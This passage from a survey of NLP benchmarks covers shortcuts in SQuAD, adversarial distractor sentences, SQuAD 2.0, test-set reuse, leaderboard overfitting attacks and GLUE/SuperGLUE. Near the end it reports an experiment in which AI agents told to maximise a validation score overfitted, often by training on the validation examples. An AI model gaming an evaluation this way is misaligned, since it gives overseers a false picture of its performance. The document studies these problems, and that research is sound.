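The other program, FastQA, used an LSTM network. A basic version scored 58.2. Marking each passage word that also occurred in the question raised this to 71.8, and adding a second, softer measure of word overlap raised it to 74.9. With a few refinements, FastQA scored 77.1 on the hidden test set, close to BiDAF's 77.3. It had no component for comparing every passage word with every question word, although most designers had concentrated on that part. An extended version with this component scored 78.9, but Weissenborn and colleagues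 could not find any particular kind of question on which it did better.

They also read some of FastQA's answers. The simple rule would have found about 44 of 50 correct answers, and it explained about 35 of 55 errors. For example, when asked for the date of Fresno's record low temperature, FastQA gave the date of the record high, which appears in the same sentence. The errors are better evidence than the correct answers, because a careful reader would have given those correct answers too. The researchers believed other systems mostly followed the same rule, but their main evidence was those systems' similar scores.

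### Removing the question or the passage

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, looked for shortcuts that use only the question or only the passage. They made the question useless by assigning questions to passages at random, and the passage useless by replacing it with random words and scattering the possible answers among them. They then trained and tested existing systems on the altered data.

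The table gives F1 for SQuAD and accuracy for the other datasets. In Who-did-What and the Children's Book Test, a system fills in the missing word in a sentence. bAbI has 20 tasks with questions that a program generated from templates.

| Dataset | Question and passage | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |
| CNN | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
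| Children's Book Test, prepositions | 55.2 | 56.9 | 30.1 |
| bAbI, task 3 | 39 | 22 | 60 |
| bAbI, task 18 | 93 | 91 | 53 |

On some tasks, the system did as well or better with half of the input missing. The Children's Book Test provides 20 sentences of story before each gap, but one system did about as well on most of the test when given only the last sentence. SQuAD was much less vulnerable to this problem, and Kaushik and Lipton called it "an unusually carefully-designed and challenging" task.

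The gap between the datasets is partly due to their formats. Who-did-What offers an average of 3.5 names to choose from, so random guessing would often succeed, while SQuAD offers no list. SQuAD has about five questions per paragraph. Even if a system guessed every phrase that the workers had asked about, it could match only about one answer in five without the question, because it could not tell which phrase answered it. The passage-only system matched 10.9% exactly, about half that rate.

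SQuAD's good result is also consistent with Weissenborn's finding. A system that relies on the shortcut of matching a question's words to nearby words in a passage needs both texts, so it fails when either is missing.

Kaushik and Lipton recommended that anyone publishing a dataset report such scores, though they suspected that a paper might have a better chance of acceptance without them. They noted that other researchers had found similar problems in datasets of questions about images and in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The same kind of test is useful for exams written for people. *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests* (Raina, Liusie and Gales, 2023) found that systems did significantly better than chance without seeing the passage, because general knowledge was enough to answer some of the questions.

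### Adding a misleading sentence

A more direct way to detect word matching is to add a sentence that resembles the question but does not answer it. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) did this with 1,000 questions from SQuAD's development set. One passage says that John Elway led the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38. Asked which quarterback was 38 in that game, a BiDAF ensemble correctly answered "John Elway". When Jia and Liang added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the end of the passage, the ensemble changed its answer to "Jeff Dean".

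A program wrote the first draft of each sentence. Given the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", it replaced "ABC" with "NBC" and "domestic" with "foreign" so that the new sentence would be about something else. It then chose a false answer, "Central Park", from a fixed list and produced "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowdworkers corrected the grammar and rejected any sentence that was still ungrammatical or conflicted with the correct answer.

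In the milder version of the test, Jia and Liang added one approved sentence chosen at random. In the harsher version, they tried up to five on each system and kept the one that led to the worst answer. The table gives the F1 scores, including later results for BERT and XLNet that Bowman collected in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021).

| | Original passage | Random sentence | Worst sentence |
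|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 systems (2017) | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| ReasoNet, ensemble (2017) | 81.1 | 49.8 | 39.4 |
| BERT, smaller version (2018) | 87 | 72 | 64 |
| XLNet, smaller version (2019) | 89 | 77 | 69 |
| People, by majority vote | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

Adding one randomly chosen sentence lowered the 2017 systems' scores by almost 29 points on average and people's scores by only 3.4. The human score fell further in the harsher version, mainly because that version counts the worst of up to five attempts and people sometimes make mistakes. When the four systems that Jia and Liang studied most closely gave wrong answers, the answers came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people.

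The errors also suggest that the systems relied on word matching. Of the questions that the BiDAF ensemble still answered correctly, 41.5% shared a sequence of four words with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong. When the true sentence closely repeated the question, the false one was less likely to be the better match. The ranking also changed, with the single-model version of Mnemonic Reader moving from seventh on the original passages to first on both altered versions.

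Jia and Liang also had a program search for the ten words that most lowered a particular system's score, even if the words made no sense together. This reduced the average F1 of four systems from 75.7 to 6.7. However, the words that reduced one Match-LSTM model's F1 to 7.6 left a BiDAF model's at 57.1, so this result reflects the weaknesses of each system more than a common shortcut.

Training on altered passages helped a BiDAF model mainly against the kind of alteration it had been trained on. Its score in the harsher test rose from 34.8 to 70.4. But when Jia and Liang put the misleading sentence at the start of the passage and used different false answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2. It had apparently learned a new shortcut, which was to ignore the last sentence and reject names like Jeff Dean.

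BERT and XLNet made much more progress, as the table shows, though adding a random sentence still lowered XLNet's score by about 12 points. Bowman complained that researchers kept citing the 2017 result as if it described current systems, even though models from 2019 had already halved the error rate.

### SQuAD 2.0

Rajpurkar and colleagues thought that one cause of these failures was the guarantee that every question had an answer in its passage. In June 2018 they removed that guarantee with SQuAD 2.0, which combined the existing questions with 53,775 new ones that the passage does not answer. Systems now had to decide when to abstain.

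Crowdworkers wrote the new questions while looking at the passage and its existing questions. Each question had to be about something in the passage, and the passage had to contain a phrase that looked like an answer. One passage mentions a 1937 treaty on whaling just before the Bald Eagle Protection Act. A worker asked, "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" The passage does not give the name, but a system that looks for a title near the right words will choose the Bald Eagle Protection Act.

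Rajpurkar and his co-authors examined 100 of the new questions from the development set:

| Why the passage gives no answer | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A name, number or date differs | The passage gives a forecast from the third report, and the question is about the fourth | 21% |
| The question uses an opposite | An extinction let rainforests spread, and the question is about their decline | 20% |
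| The question and passage exclude each other | A company waived a charge for some subscribers, and the question asks what it gave away unconditionally | 15% |
| The question adds or removes a negation | Hospitals outsource some work, and the question asks what they have never outsourced | 9% |
| Nothing meets the question's condition | Troops left a city and came back, and the question asks when they left for good | 4% |
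| The information is missing for another reason | The passage says which bacterium caused the Black Death, and the question asks who discovered it | 24% |
| The passage does contain an answer | The worker made a mistake | 7% |

On an unanswerable question, abstaining scores 1 and any answer scores 0, for both exact match and F1. The first systems estimated the probability that a question had no answer and abstained when that probability exceeded a threshold, which the researchers chose using the development set. In the test set, 4,332 of the 8,862 questions are unanswerable, so a program that always abstains scores 48.9%.

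The best of the first three systems scored 66.3, compared with 89.5 for people and 85.8 for the same type of system on SQuAD 1.1. About half of the system's wrong answers to unanswerable questions exactly matched the misleading phrase that the worker had picked out. Unanswerable questions produced by a program were much easier. The same type of system scored 89.6 when they were made by swapping words in existing questions and 83.0 when they were made by pairing questions with the wrong paragraph, compared with 67.6 on the workers' questions in the development set.

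The gap closed quickly. According to Stanford's leaderboard, the best F1 was 77.1 in September 2018, and BERT reached 83.1 in November. On 20 March 2019, less than ten months after the first entries, an ensemble from the Chinese company iFLYTEK and the Harbin Institute of Technology passed the human score on both measures, as Synced (2019), a technology news site, reported. It led by only 28 questions on exact match and 0.02 points on F1. But the human baseline, a majority vote, was harder to beat than the one for SQuAD 1.1. By June 2021 the best F1 was 93.2.

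These systems could no longer succeed by always choosing the best match. They may still have used other shortcuts, since they could learn the workers' habits from SQuAD 2.0's 43,498 unanswerable training questions. For example, if workers used "never" more often in questions meant to be unanswerable, the word would be a clue. Kaushik and Lipton's experiments covered only the original SQuAD questions, so they do not show whether SQuAD 2.0 contains such clues.

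### Is it fair to test systems on text that no user would write?

One objection is that the tests are unnatural. Nobody writing about the Super Bowl would add a remark about a "Champ Bowl", so a system could fail on that passage and still serve its users well.

The objection is weaker for unanswerable questions because people do ask them, though these questions often differ from those in SQuAD 2.0. In *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019), legal experts examined 573 unanswerable questions about companies' privacy policies. Of the relevant ones, 32% were vague or ambiguous, and nearly all the others asked about something a privacy policy could reasonably be expected to cover but the policy in question did not. In a sample of 100 unanswerable search queries, 20 were not questions. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) also identifies questions with false premises and questions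 whose answers are in another document. SQuAD 2.0 contains few questions like these because its writers had the passage in front of them and were trying to mislead a system.

Adding a sentence to a passage shows which cue a system relies on. In ordinary SQuAD passages, the sentence that best matches the question usually contains the answer, so a system that only matches words can score as well as one that understands the sentence. The added sentence resembles the question but doesn't answer it, so it can mislead a system that only matches words. People's scores barely changed, so the passages were still clear.

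Both sides are right about different uses of the score. An F1 of 36.4 is a poor estimate of how often a system would fail its users, especially because Jia and Liang chose the worst sentence for each system. Bowman points out that if a system makes any errors, somebody can build a test from them on which it scores zero. This criticism does not apply to the milder test, for which Jia and Liang chose sentences independently of the system. The drop from 75.4 to 46.6 on that test is therefore good evidence that the systems of 2017 relied heavily on word matching, even if no user would type such a sentence.

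### Models of 2025 and 2026

Recent models do well on SQuAD 2.0 even without training on it specifically. In *SAGE-QA*, Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (2026) gave several models 10,000 questions from the public development set and told them to return an empty answer when the passage didn't contain one. The last column shows how often each model answered a question that SQuAD marks as unanswerable.

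| Model | Exact match | Unanswerable questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.7 | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.4 | 28.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, trained on SQuAD 2.0 | 94.2 | 5.4% |

Claude and Gemini were close to the human exact-match score of 86.3 on the full development set. Many of their remaining errors may be faults in the dataset. A separate model, used as a judge, classified over 90% of the answers they gave to supposedly unanswerable questions as supported by the passage. These came to 10.3% of all the unanswerable questions for Gemini and 7.7% for Claude, which is close to the 7% that Rajpurkar and his co-authors had found to be answerable. Some of the same misleading phrases could have caused the judge to err, and Sekharan and colleagues do not treat its verdicts as proof.

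Exact match also penalises models that write their own answers instead of copying a span. One reference answer is "round trip through all sites in Milan", and a correct paraphrase scores zero. Training on SQuAD 2.0 teaches a model to copy the workers' choice of words, which probably explains part of Llama's 23-point gain. The questions have also been public since 2018, so they may have been in the training data of any of these models.

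Models do worse when nobody tells them that a question may have no answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combined SQuAD 2.0 with 19 other datasets and tested models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and o1. The models often answered when they should have abstained, and larger Llama models were hardly better than small ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less often, on average, than the models they were built from. They sometimes expressed doubt in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer. A prompt describing when to abstain helped considerably, which may explain much of the difference from the SAGE-QA results.

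Researchers still use SQuAD 2.0 for this purpose. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) includes its questions in a test of whether models abstain. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) instead makes solvable language puzzles unsolvable by deleting a single example from each. Each unsolvable puzzle is otherwise identical to its solvable version, so the wording of the question cannot reveal whether the puzzle is solvable.

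Irrelevant text also remains a problem. *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that simple distractors at the end of a prompt could reduce the accuracy of reasoning models by up to 60%. Further training raised one small model's score on a mathematics test with distractors from 4.9% to 57.8%. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) also found that irrelevant material easily misled models, and introduced a training set with many kinds of distractor, from random documents to text that closely resembles the relevant passage. That variety matters because BiDAF, when trained on only one kind of misleading sentence, had learned little more than to ignore the end of the passage.

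## New test sets for SQuAD and the question of test-set reuse

A system that relies on a shortcut can score too high even on an unused test set. Reusing a test set is a separate risk. By 2020 Stanford had run more than 100 systems on the same 9,533 hidden questions, so part of the rise in F1 from 51 to 95 could be adaptive overfitting to those questions.

### How far a test score can be from the truth

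Suppose a team finishes its system before learning anything about the test set. The system's true score is the average it would get on an endless supply of similar questions, and its test score differs from this only by chance. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the difference. On *n* independent questions, each worth between 0 and 1, the probability that the two scores differ by more than ε is at most

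2 × exp(−2ε²*n*).

With 9,533 questions, this limit is 5% when ε is about 0.014, so the test score has at least a 95% chance of being within 1.4 points of the true score. For *k* systems, the probability that at least one test score is off by more than ε is at most *k* times this limit. At the same 95% level, the margin is 2.1 points for 100 systems and only 3.0 points for a million.

These margins hold only if nobody used earlier test scores to design a system. As Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, explain, Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies once a team uses one score to decide what to submit next. In the worst case, the error then grows in proportion to

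√(*k*/*n*).

For 100 systems and SQuAD's test set, this is about 0.10, or 10 points. This is only a rough estimate, because the theory gives the growth rate but not the constant that multiplies it.

SQuAD also breaks the assumption that the questions are independent. They come from only 46 articles, about 207 questions each, and a system that does poorly on one article may miss many of its questions. In the extreme case, a system would get all the questions about an article right or all of them wrong. The test set would then amount to 46 observations, and the margin for a single system would be 20 points instead of 1.4. The real dependence is surely much weaker, but it means the inequality does not strictly guarantee the smaller margins.

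### Gaining points from feedback alone

Blum and Hardt describe how somebody could overfit to a leaderboard on purpose. In a competition with 4,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers the organisers keep secret, a participant could submit many files of random answers and keep the ones that score at least 50%. The final entry would give each question the answer that most of the kept files gave.

On average, the kept files answer about 50.6% of the questions correctly. Each is barely better than chance, but a majority vote combines their small advantages. After 100 random files the final entry would score about 53.6%, and after 1,000 about 61%. The participant has learned nothing about the subject, so the same method would still get 50% on new questions. Blum and Hardt simulated this with 12,000 random answers, of which the leaderboard used 4,000. The final entry's leaderboard score was much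 too high, while its score on the other 8,000 stayed close to 50%.

On 9,533 yes-or-no questions, 100 random files would gain about 2.3 points, well short of 10. The attack would be weaker still on SQuAD, where a random span is almost never right. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved that the worst-case error shrinks as the number of possible answers grows. With many possible answers, their limit is roughly *k*/*n* for *k* systems and *n* questions, ignoring constants and logarithms, or about 1 point for 100 systems. This limit does not apply exactly to SQuAD, because its spans are not a fixed list of classes. A team could also avoid the limit by building two good systems and choosing between their answers at random, which would reduce each question to a choice between two answers.

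### Leaderboards that reveal less

Blum and Hardt proposed a leaderboard called the Ladder, which publishes a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Submitting random answers then reveals little about the test set, because each new record makes the next one less likely. The leaderboard's error grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. When Blum and Hardt applied a version of the Ladder to 1,785 real entries in a photo-rating competition on the contest website Kaggle, the top of the ranking hardly changed.

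*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that guaranteeing an error of at most 1 point would take about a million test examples, and notes that a participant with unlimited accounts could still cheat.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, proposed a more general method, the reusable holdout. They first showed the problem using 20,000 artificial examples, half for training and half for testing. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They picked 500 attributes that seemed related to the label in both halves and combined them into a classifier, which scored over 63% on the test half.

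Their algorithm, Thresholdout, controls the researcher's access to the test set. When a researcher asks for a score, it compares the training score with the test score. If the two are close, it returns only the training score, so the researcher learns almost nothing new about the test set. If they are far apart, it returns the test score with a little random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget, and it stops answering when the budget runs out. The noise limits how much any single test example can affect the answers, an idea from privacy research. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false result, although its answers could be off by up to 4 points. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, explains that the number of safe uses grows roughly as the square of the number of test examples.

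Stanford gave SQuAD teams their ordinary scores, so the leaderboard's reliability depended on researchers not behaving like Blum and Hardt's attacker. Testing the models on new questions was the only way to find out whether they had done so.

### Repeating the original procedure

Miller and colleagues collected those questions in a replication of SQuAD. They drew 48 new articles from the original list of 10,000, using the text as it stood around June 2016, when SQuAD came out. They also made three test sets from other sources: *New York Times* articles from 2015, Reddit posts from January 2016, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. In all four test sets, they matched passage lengths to SQuAD's.

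Stanford supplied its original code where it could. The new crowdworkers had the same instructions, web page and time per task as the first ones, and the same pay after adjusting for inflation. The two differences were that Miller and colleagues hired workers directly through Amazon Mechanical Turk, because the platform Stanford had used no longer existed, and that each task covered at most five paragraphs instead of a whole article. The researchers then reran more than 100 submitted systems without changing them.

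A system's score can fall on a new test set for three reasons, which Miller and colleagues separate as follows:

old score − new score = (old score − true score on the old source)
+ (true score on the old source − true score on the new source)
+ (true score on the new source − new score)

The first term is the adaptivity gap, which is large if researchers have overfitted to the old test set. The second is the distribution gap, the effect of distribution shift. The third is sampling error in the new test set, which is typically within 0.6 points for the new Wikipedia questions if they are treated as independent.

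The table shows how much lower F1 was on each new test set than on the original SQuAD. The human scores come from Miller and his co-authors, who answered about 1,000 questions from each set.

| New test set | Articles, posts or reviews | Questions | Average fall, systems | Fall, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 48 | 7,938 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| *New York Times* | 797 | 10,065 | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 1,969 | 9,803 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
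| Amazon | 1,909 | 9,885 | 17.4 | 3.0 |

### The new Wikipedia questions

On new Wikipedia text, 95% of the systems scored within 2.7 points of their original F1. The old and new scores lay almost exactly on a straight line (R² = 0.99), and each extra point on the old test set came with about 0.92 points on the new one. With adaptive overfitting, new scores would have levelled off while old scores continued to rise.

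| System | Original test set | New Wikipedia | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 81.7 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 85.7 |
| BERT, large baseline | 92.7 | 90.8 | 80.8 |
| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 85.9 | 83.8 | 69.2 |
| Jenga | 82.8 | 80.1 | 64.1 |
| BiDAF (AllenNLP version) | 77.2 | 76.5 | 56.2 |
| *People* | *95.1* | *92.4* | *92.1* |

Between BiDAF and XLNet, F1 rose by 17.9 points on the original test set and 15.8 on the new one, so about 88% of the gain carried over. Slightly harder questions or less consistent reference answers in the new set would lower the best systems' scores most, and they explain the 2.1-point difference more plausibly than mild overfitting does. People, who had not tuned anything to the original questions, also scored 2.7 points lower on the new ones. The drop from the original set to the new one also did not grow steadily over time.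 Jenga dropped as much as XLNet, and BERT dropped less than either.

Another check compared scores on the hidden test set with scores on the public development set, where overfitting should have been worse because teams used it constantly. The scores matched closely for all but three systems, whose developers had trained them on the development questions. The comparison could therefore detect overfitting when it was severe.

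### What the replication could have missed

The replication could not have detected overfitting of a few tenths of a point. XLNet led XLNet-123 by 0.2 points on the original test set, while the margin of error for each on the new Wikipedia questions was about half a point. The results are strong evidence that most of the progress on SQuAD was real, but not that every new record reflected a real improvement.

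The experiment also measures only the sum of the three terms, so easier new questions could have hidden some overfitting. The human scores suggest that the new questions were harder, but those scores cover about 1,000 questions per set, and the original questions that people answered came from the development set.

All the new questions came from the same procedure as the old ones, so a system that matched words without understanding the passage would have found the same cues in both. The result is therefore compatible with Jia and Liang's finding that one misleading sentence could sharply lower a system's score. It also does not settle whether parsing researchers overfitted to section 23, whose answers they had.

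### News, Reddit and product reviews

Scores on the new Wikipedia test set were so close to the originals that the larger drops on the other three test sets must come mainly from the change of source. Compared with their scores on the new Wikipedia questions, systems scored roughly 2 points lower on the *New York Times*, 12.5 lower on Reddit and 16 lower on Amazon, while human scores dropped by almost nothing. The change of source is a natural distribution shift, since none of the passages were written to mislead a system.

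Systems with higher SQuAD scores lost fewer F1 points on Amazon reviews. BiDAF lost 21.0 and XLNet-123 lost 9.2, and on average each extra point on SQuAD came with an extra 1.36 points on Amazon. However, the better systems' shortfall from a perfect score of 100 grew by a larger factor. BiDAF's nearly doubled, from 22.8 to 43.8, while XLNet-123's almost tripled, from 5.1 to 14.3. Progress on SQuAD carried over to product reviews, but the best systems were much further behind people there than on the SQuAD leaderboard.

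The ranking of the top systems also became less reliable. XLNet was first on both Wikipedia test sets but fifth on Amazon. On the *New York Times* it lost nearly 10 points of F1 and 40 of exact match, far more than similar systems. Replacing unusual characters and punctuation did not remove the drop.

Miller and colleagues could not explain why the Reddit and Amazon sets were so hard. They labelled 192 questions from each set and found that about a fifth of those on Reddit and Amazon required general knowledge to connect the question with the passage, compared with 8% in SQuAD. But adjusting for the kinds of reasoning required explained almost none of the drop in scores. Differences in answer type and grammar also explained little.

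More varied training data helped some systems. Miller and colleagues tested entries from a 2019 contest whose participants had trained on six question-answering datasets, including SQuAD. The best entry, Delphi, beat every SQuAD system on the Reddit and Amazon test sets, but many of the others were hardly more robust than systems trained on SQuAD alone. All performed well below people.

### ImageNet and Kaggle

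Before the SQuAD replication, Benjamin Recht, one of Miller's co-authors, and others had built new test sets for two image benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, report that accuracy fell by 11% to 14% on ImageNet and 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10. These falls are much larger than the one on new Wikipedia questions, but the systems again kept nearly the same order, and the relationship between old and new scores was close to a straight line. Fregonara and his co-authors attribute most of the fall to distribution shift, although a test set built from scratch makes the effect of distribution shift hard to separate from that of test-set reuse.

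Kaggle competitions avoid that difficulty because the organisers usually divide one test set at random into a public and a private part. Participants see their scores on the public part throughout the competition and on the private part only at the end. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the two scores in 120 competitions and found little overfitting, even in one with more than 35,000 submissions. Among the best tenth of the entries, which had the most opportunity to adapt to the public part, the two scores sometimes differed by more than chance would explain, but usually by less than 1 point.

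The exceptions mostly had obvious faults. One competition had not split its data at random, another had only 90 public test examples, and a third had about 4,000 brain recordings from just seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum, slightly more than SQuAD has. Examples from the same source, such as recordings of one person, are less informative than the same number of independent examples. This also applies to questions drawn from SQuAD's 46 articles.

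### Why reuse did so little harm

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, review several explanations for why reusing test sets has caused little overfitting. One is that competing systems are very similar. If two systems do equally well on 9,000 of SQuAD's test questions, luck can separate their scores only on the other 533, so 100 similar systems have far fewer chances to overfit than 100 unrelated ones. The large number of possible answers, which Feldman and his co-authors studied, may also limit overfitting.

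Bertran and his co-authors favour a different explanation, that successful methods are simple enough to describe in a few words. A short description has little room for the peculiarities of a test set. They tested this with AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus, which did machine-learning research on eight datasets. One agent tried up to several hundred changes to a program, checking its score on the same validation data each time. The program's scores on separate, unseen data stayed close to its validation scores throughout. Another agent then summarised the method in at most 32 tokens (pieces of words), and a third rebuilt the program from the summary and the training data. The rebuilt program came within 5% of the original validation result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases.

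When the researchers gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the agents overfitted. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data. None of these 38 advantages remained after a summary of up to 128 tokens.

The experiment is better evidence than the formal guarantee behind it. For a test set of SQuAD's size and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the guarantee for a 32-token summary would only limit overfitting to about 14 points, because it covers every possible string of tokens, including meaningless ones. But the overfitting in the experiment was blatant, since agents often trained on the validation examples. It is less clear whether short summaries would expose the gradual overfitting that could build up over years of published results.

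Rankings can also stay the same because every system gains about the same amount from overfitting. Fregonara and colleagues tested this by training 36,000 models on two image datasets and three language tasks from GLUE, a later benchmark. For each of eight designs per dataset, they tried 30 random combinations of settings and chose the best one using either validation data or the test set. Choosing on the test set raised accuracy by less than 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, but by 1.3 to 2.8 points on a small GLUE task about whether one sentence follows from another. When they chose settings on the test set for every design, only two pairs of adjacent designs in the rankings swapped places across all five datasets, but doing so for just one design at a time changed the ranking in 18 of the 40 cases.

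Fregonara and his co-authors picked the settings at random, and they acknowledge that a search guided by earlier scores could overfit more. Their results are therefore reassuring about a common bad habit, but less reassuring about researchers who study a leaderboard and build on whatever has worked.

Blum and Hardt offered an explanation for that case too. If researchers react only when a system clearly beats the previous best, they are in effect using the Ladder, and small accidental differences never influence their designs. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) argues that this protection weakens when a benchmark reports many scores. A system can then be the best on one task or under some weighting of the tasks, so many more submissions count as improvements, and each reveals something about the test set. Allouah and Duchi proved that even if the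 number of tasks grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, the worst case becomes as bad as if the leaderboard had revealed every score.

They then attacked four benchmarks for language models, using a version of the majority-vote trick. For each submission, they randomly chose which of two existing models would answer each question. The final submission combined the choices that had seemed to help. It never came first on unseen questions. With feedback on individual tasks, it came first on the reused questions in 88% to 100% of trials, depending on the benchmark. With feedback only on new records in the overall score, it did so in 1% to 76% of trials.

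The attacks used 2,048 or 32,768 submissions, far more than SQuAD received. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary research has the same problem. SQuAD's leaderboard reported only two closely related scores, exact match and F1, so its good result is weaker evidence about benchmarks that report a separate score for each of many tasks.

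## GLUE and later benchmarks: saturation and contamination

SQuAD tested one skill, but by 2018 pre-trained networks were raising scores on many language tasks at once. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) combined nine existing English datasets into General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE), a benchmark designed to reward such networks. Its leaderboard ranked systems by their average score over the nine tasks.

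### Nine tasks under one average

In one task, a system judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and in another, whether a film review is positive. In three more, it judges how close two sentences are in meaning. The other four are forms of natural language inference, in which the system judges whether one sentence follows from another. The training sets range from 634 examples to 393,000. The organisers included small ones to favour systems that could apply what they had learned elsewhere.

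One of the inference tasks, QNLI, came from SQuAD. The organisers paired each SQuAD question with each sentence of its paragraph, and a system had to decide whether the sentence contained the answer. They removed pairs with few words in common, which made word matching a less reliable shortcut. A system no longer had to find the exact span, but it could not assume that an answer was present. The first release had a flaw that let systems solve an easier problem, so the organisers replaced it. BERT's score rose by 1.6 points on the new version, so QNLI scores from the two versions are not comparable.

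SQuAD teams had to submit their programs, while GLUE teams ran their own systems on published test examples and uploaded the predictions. Only four of GLUE's nine tasks had test sets whose correct answers had never been public.

GLUE's average score gave every task the same weight, whatever the size of its test set. The test sets ranged from 146 examples for WNLI to 391,000 for the task on duplicate questions from the website Quora, so one WNLI example affected the average about as much as 2,700 Quora question pairs.

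WNLI tests whether a system can tell what a pronoun refers to when the grammar allows more than one answer. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" means the councilmen. With "advocated" in place of "feared", "they" means the demonstrators.

### How a system passed GLUE's human score

In May 2019, Nangia and Bowman (2019) published the first human score for GLUE's nine tasks in *Human vs. Muppet*. They gave crowdworkers brief instructions and 20 practice examples for each task, then took the majority vote of five workers on up to 500 test examples. The average human score across the tasks was 87.1. On 24 May, the best system, an early version of Microsoft's MT-DNN, scored 83.9. Microsoft reported that a new version reached 87.6 on 6 June.

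Most of the gain came from WNLI. Earlier systems, including BERT, had scored 65.1% on it, the score a program gets by always choosing the more common answer. A new method raised this to 89.0%, or 35 more correct answers out of 146. Those 35 answers added about 2.7 points to the nine-task average. Without them, the system would have stayed about two points below the human average. People were still well ahead on WNLI itself, at 95.9%.

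The human score was also too easy to beat on some tasks. On the Quora pairs, the workers had an F1 of 59.5 and BERT 72.1. BERT was trained on 364,000 labelled pairs, while Nangia and Bowman could not work out instructions that matched Quora's labels. On the examples where all five workers agreed, the human average across tasks rose to 93.7 and BERT's to 83.5, which widened the gap from 6.6 points to 10.2. With at most 500 training examples per task, BERT's average on the full test fell from 80.5 to 68.5. As with SQuAD, part of a system's advantage came from training on many examples that followed the annotators' conventions.

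### SuperGLUE

GLUE's organisers had already introduced a successor, *SuperGLUE*, in May 2019, with eight harder tasks, because they considered GLUE no longer suitable for measuring progress (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019). They had asked other researchers to propose tasks, received about 30 proposals, and discarded those that were too easy for BERT or too hard for people without long training. They kept two of GLUE's hardest tasks, including a new version of the pronoun test.

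The human score was 89.8, and the best BERT baseline scored 71.5. Some of that gap arose because the organisers had selected tasks on which BERT did badly. They expected the gap to be hard to close and thought significant progress would require substantive innovations, such as learning from fewer examples.

The gap between models and the human baseline on SuperGLUE closed in about 19 months. On 29 December 2020 a Microsoft model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 89.9, and on 6 January 2021 an ensemble scored 90.3. *DeBERTa* (2020), the paper on the model, attributes the improvement to the model's larger size. The table compares the single model with the human baseline, averaging the two measures where a task has two.

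| Task | People | DeBERTa | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 89.0 | 90.4 | +1.4 |
| Inference from a speaker's commitment (CB) | 97.4 | 96.1 | −1.3 |
| Cause and effect (COPA) | 100.0 | 96.8 | −3.2 |
| Questions that need several sentences (MultiRC) | 66.9 | 76.0 | +9.1 |
| Missing names in news (ReCoRD) | 91.5 | 94.3 | +2.8 |
| Inference (RTE) | 93.6 | 93.2 | −0.4 |
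| Word senses (WiC) | 80.0 | 76.4 | −3.6 |
| Pronouns (WSC) | 100.0 | 95.9 | −4.1 |

People scored higher than the model on five of the eight tasks. Before rounding, the model's lead in the average was less than 0.09 points, about as much as one question in the pronoun test adds to the average. That lead depended entirely on MultiRC. On the other seven tasks, people averaged 93.1 and the model 91.9.

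MultiRC's human score is a weak basis for such a claim because it comes from a different version of the test set. Declerck and colleagues point out that the organisers estimated human performance on BoolQ and several other tasks from only 100 test examples. A score of 89% on 100 examples has a standard error of about 3 points, twice the model's lead on BoolQ.

Shavrina and Malykh (2021), in *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, blamed the arithmetic mean. They recalculated SuperGLUE with the geometric and harmonic means, which give more weight to low scores, and put people back in first place. However, the ranking changed because they also added two diagnostic sets that the official average leaves out. On the eight official tasks, the DeBERTa ensemble leads under all three means, and with the diagnostic sets included, people lead under all three.

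The larger of these diagnostic sets contains sentence pairs that experts wrote to test particular features of language, such as double negation. Because the set does not count towards the average, developers have little reason to work on it. In the table that Declerck and colleagues published, the model at the top of the leaderboard scored −0.4 on this set, where random guessing scores about 0 and people score 76.6.

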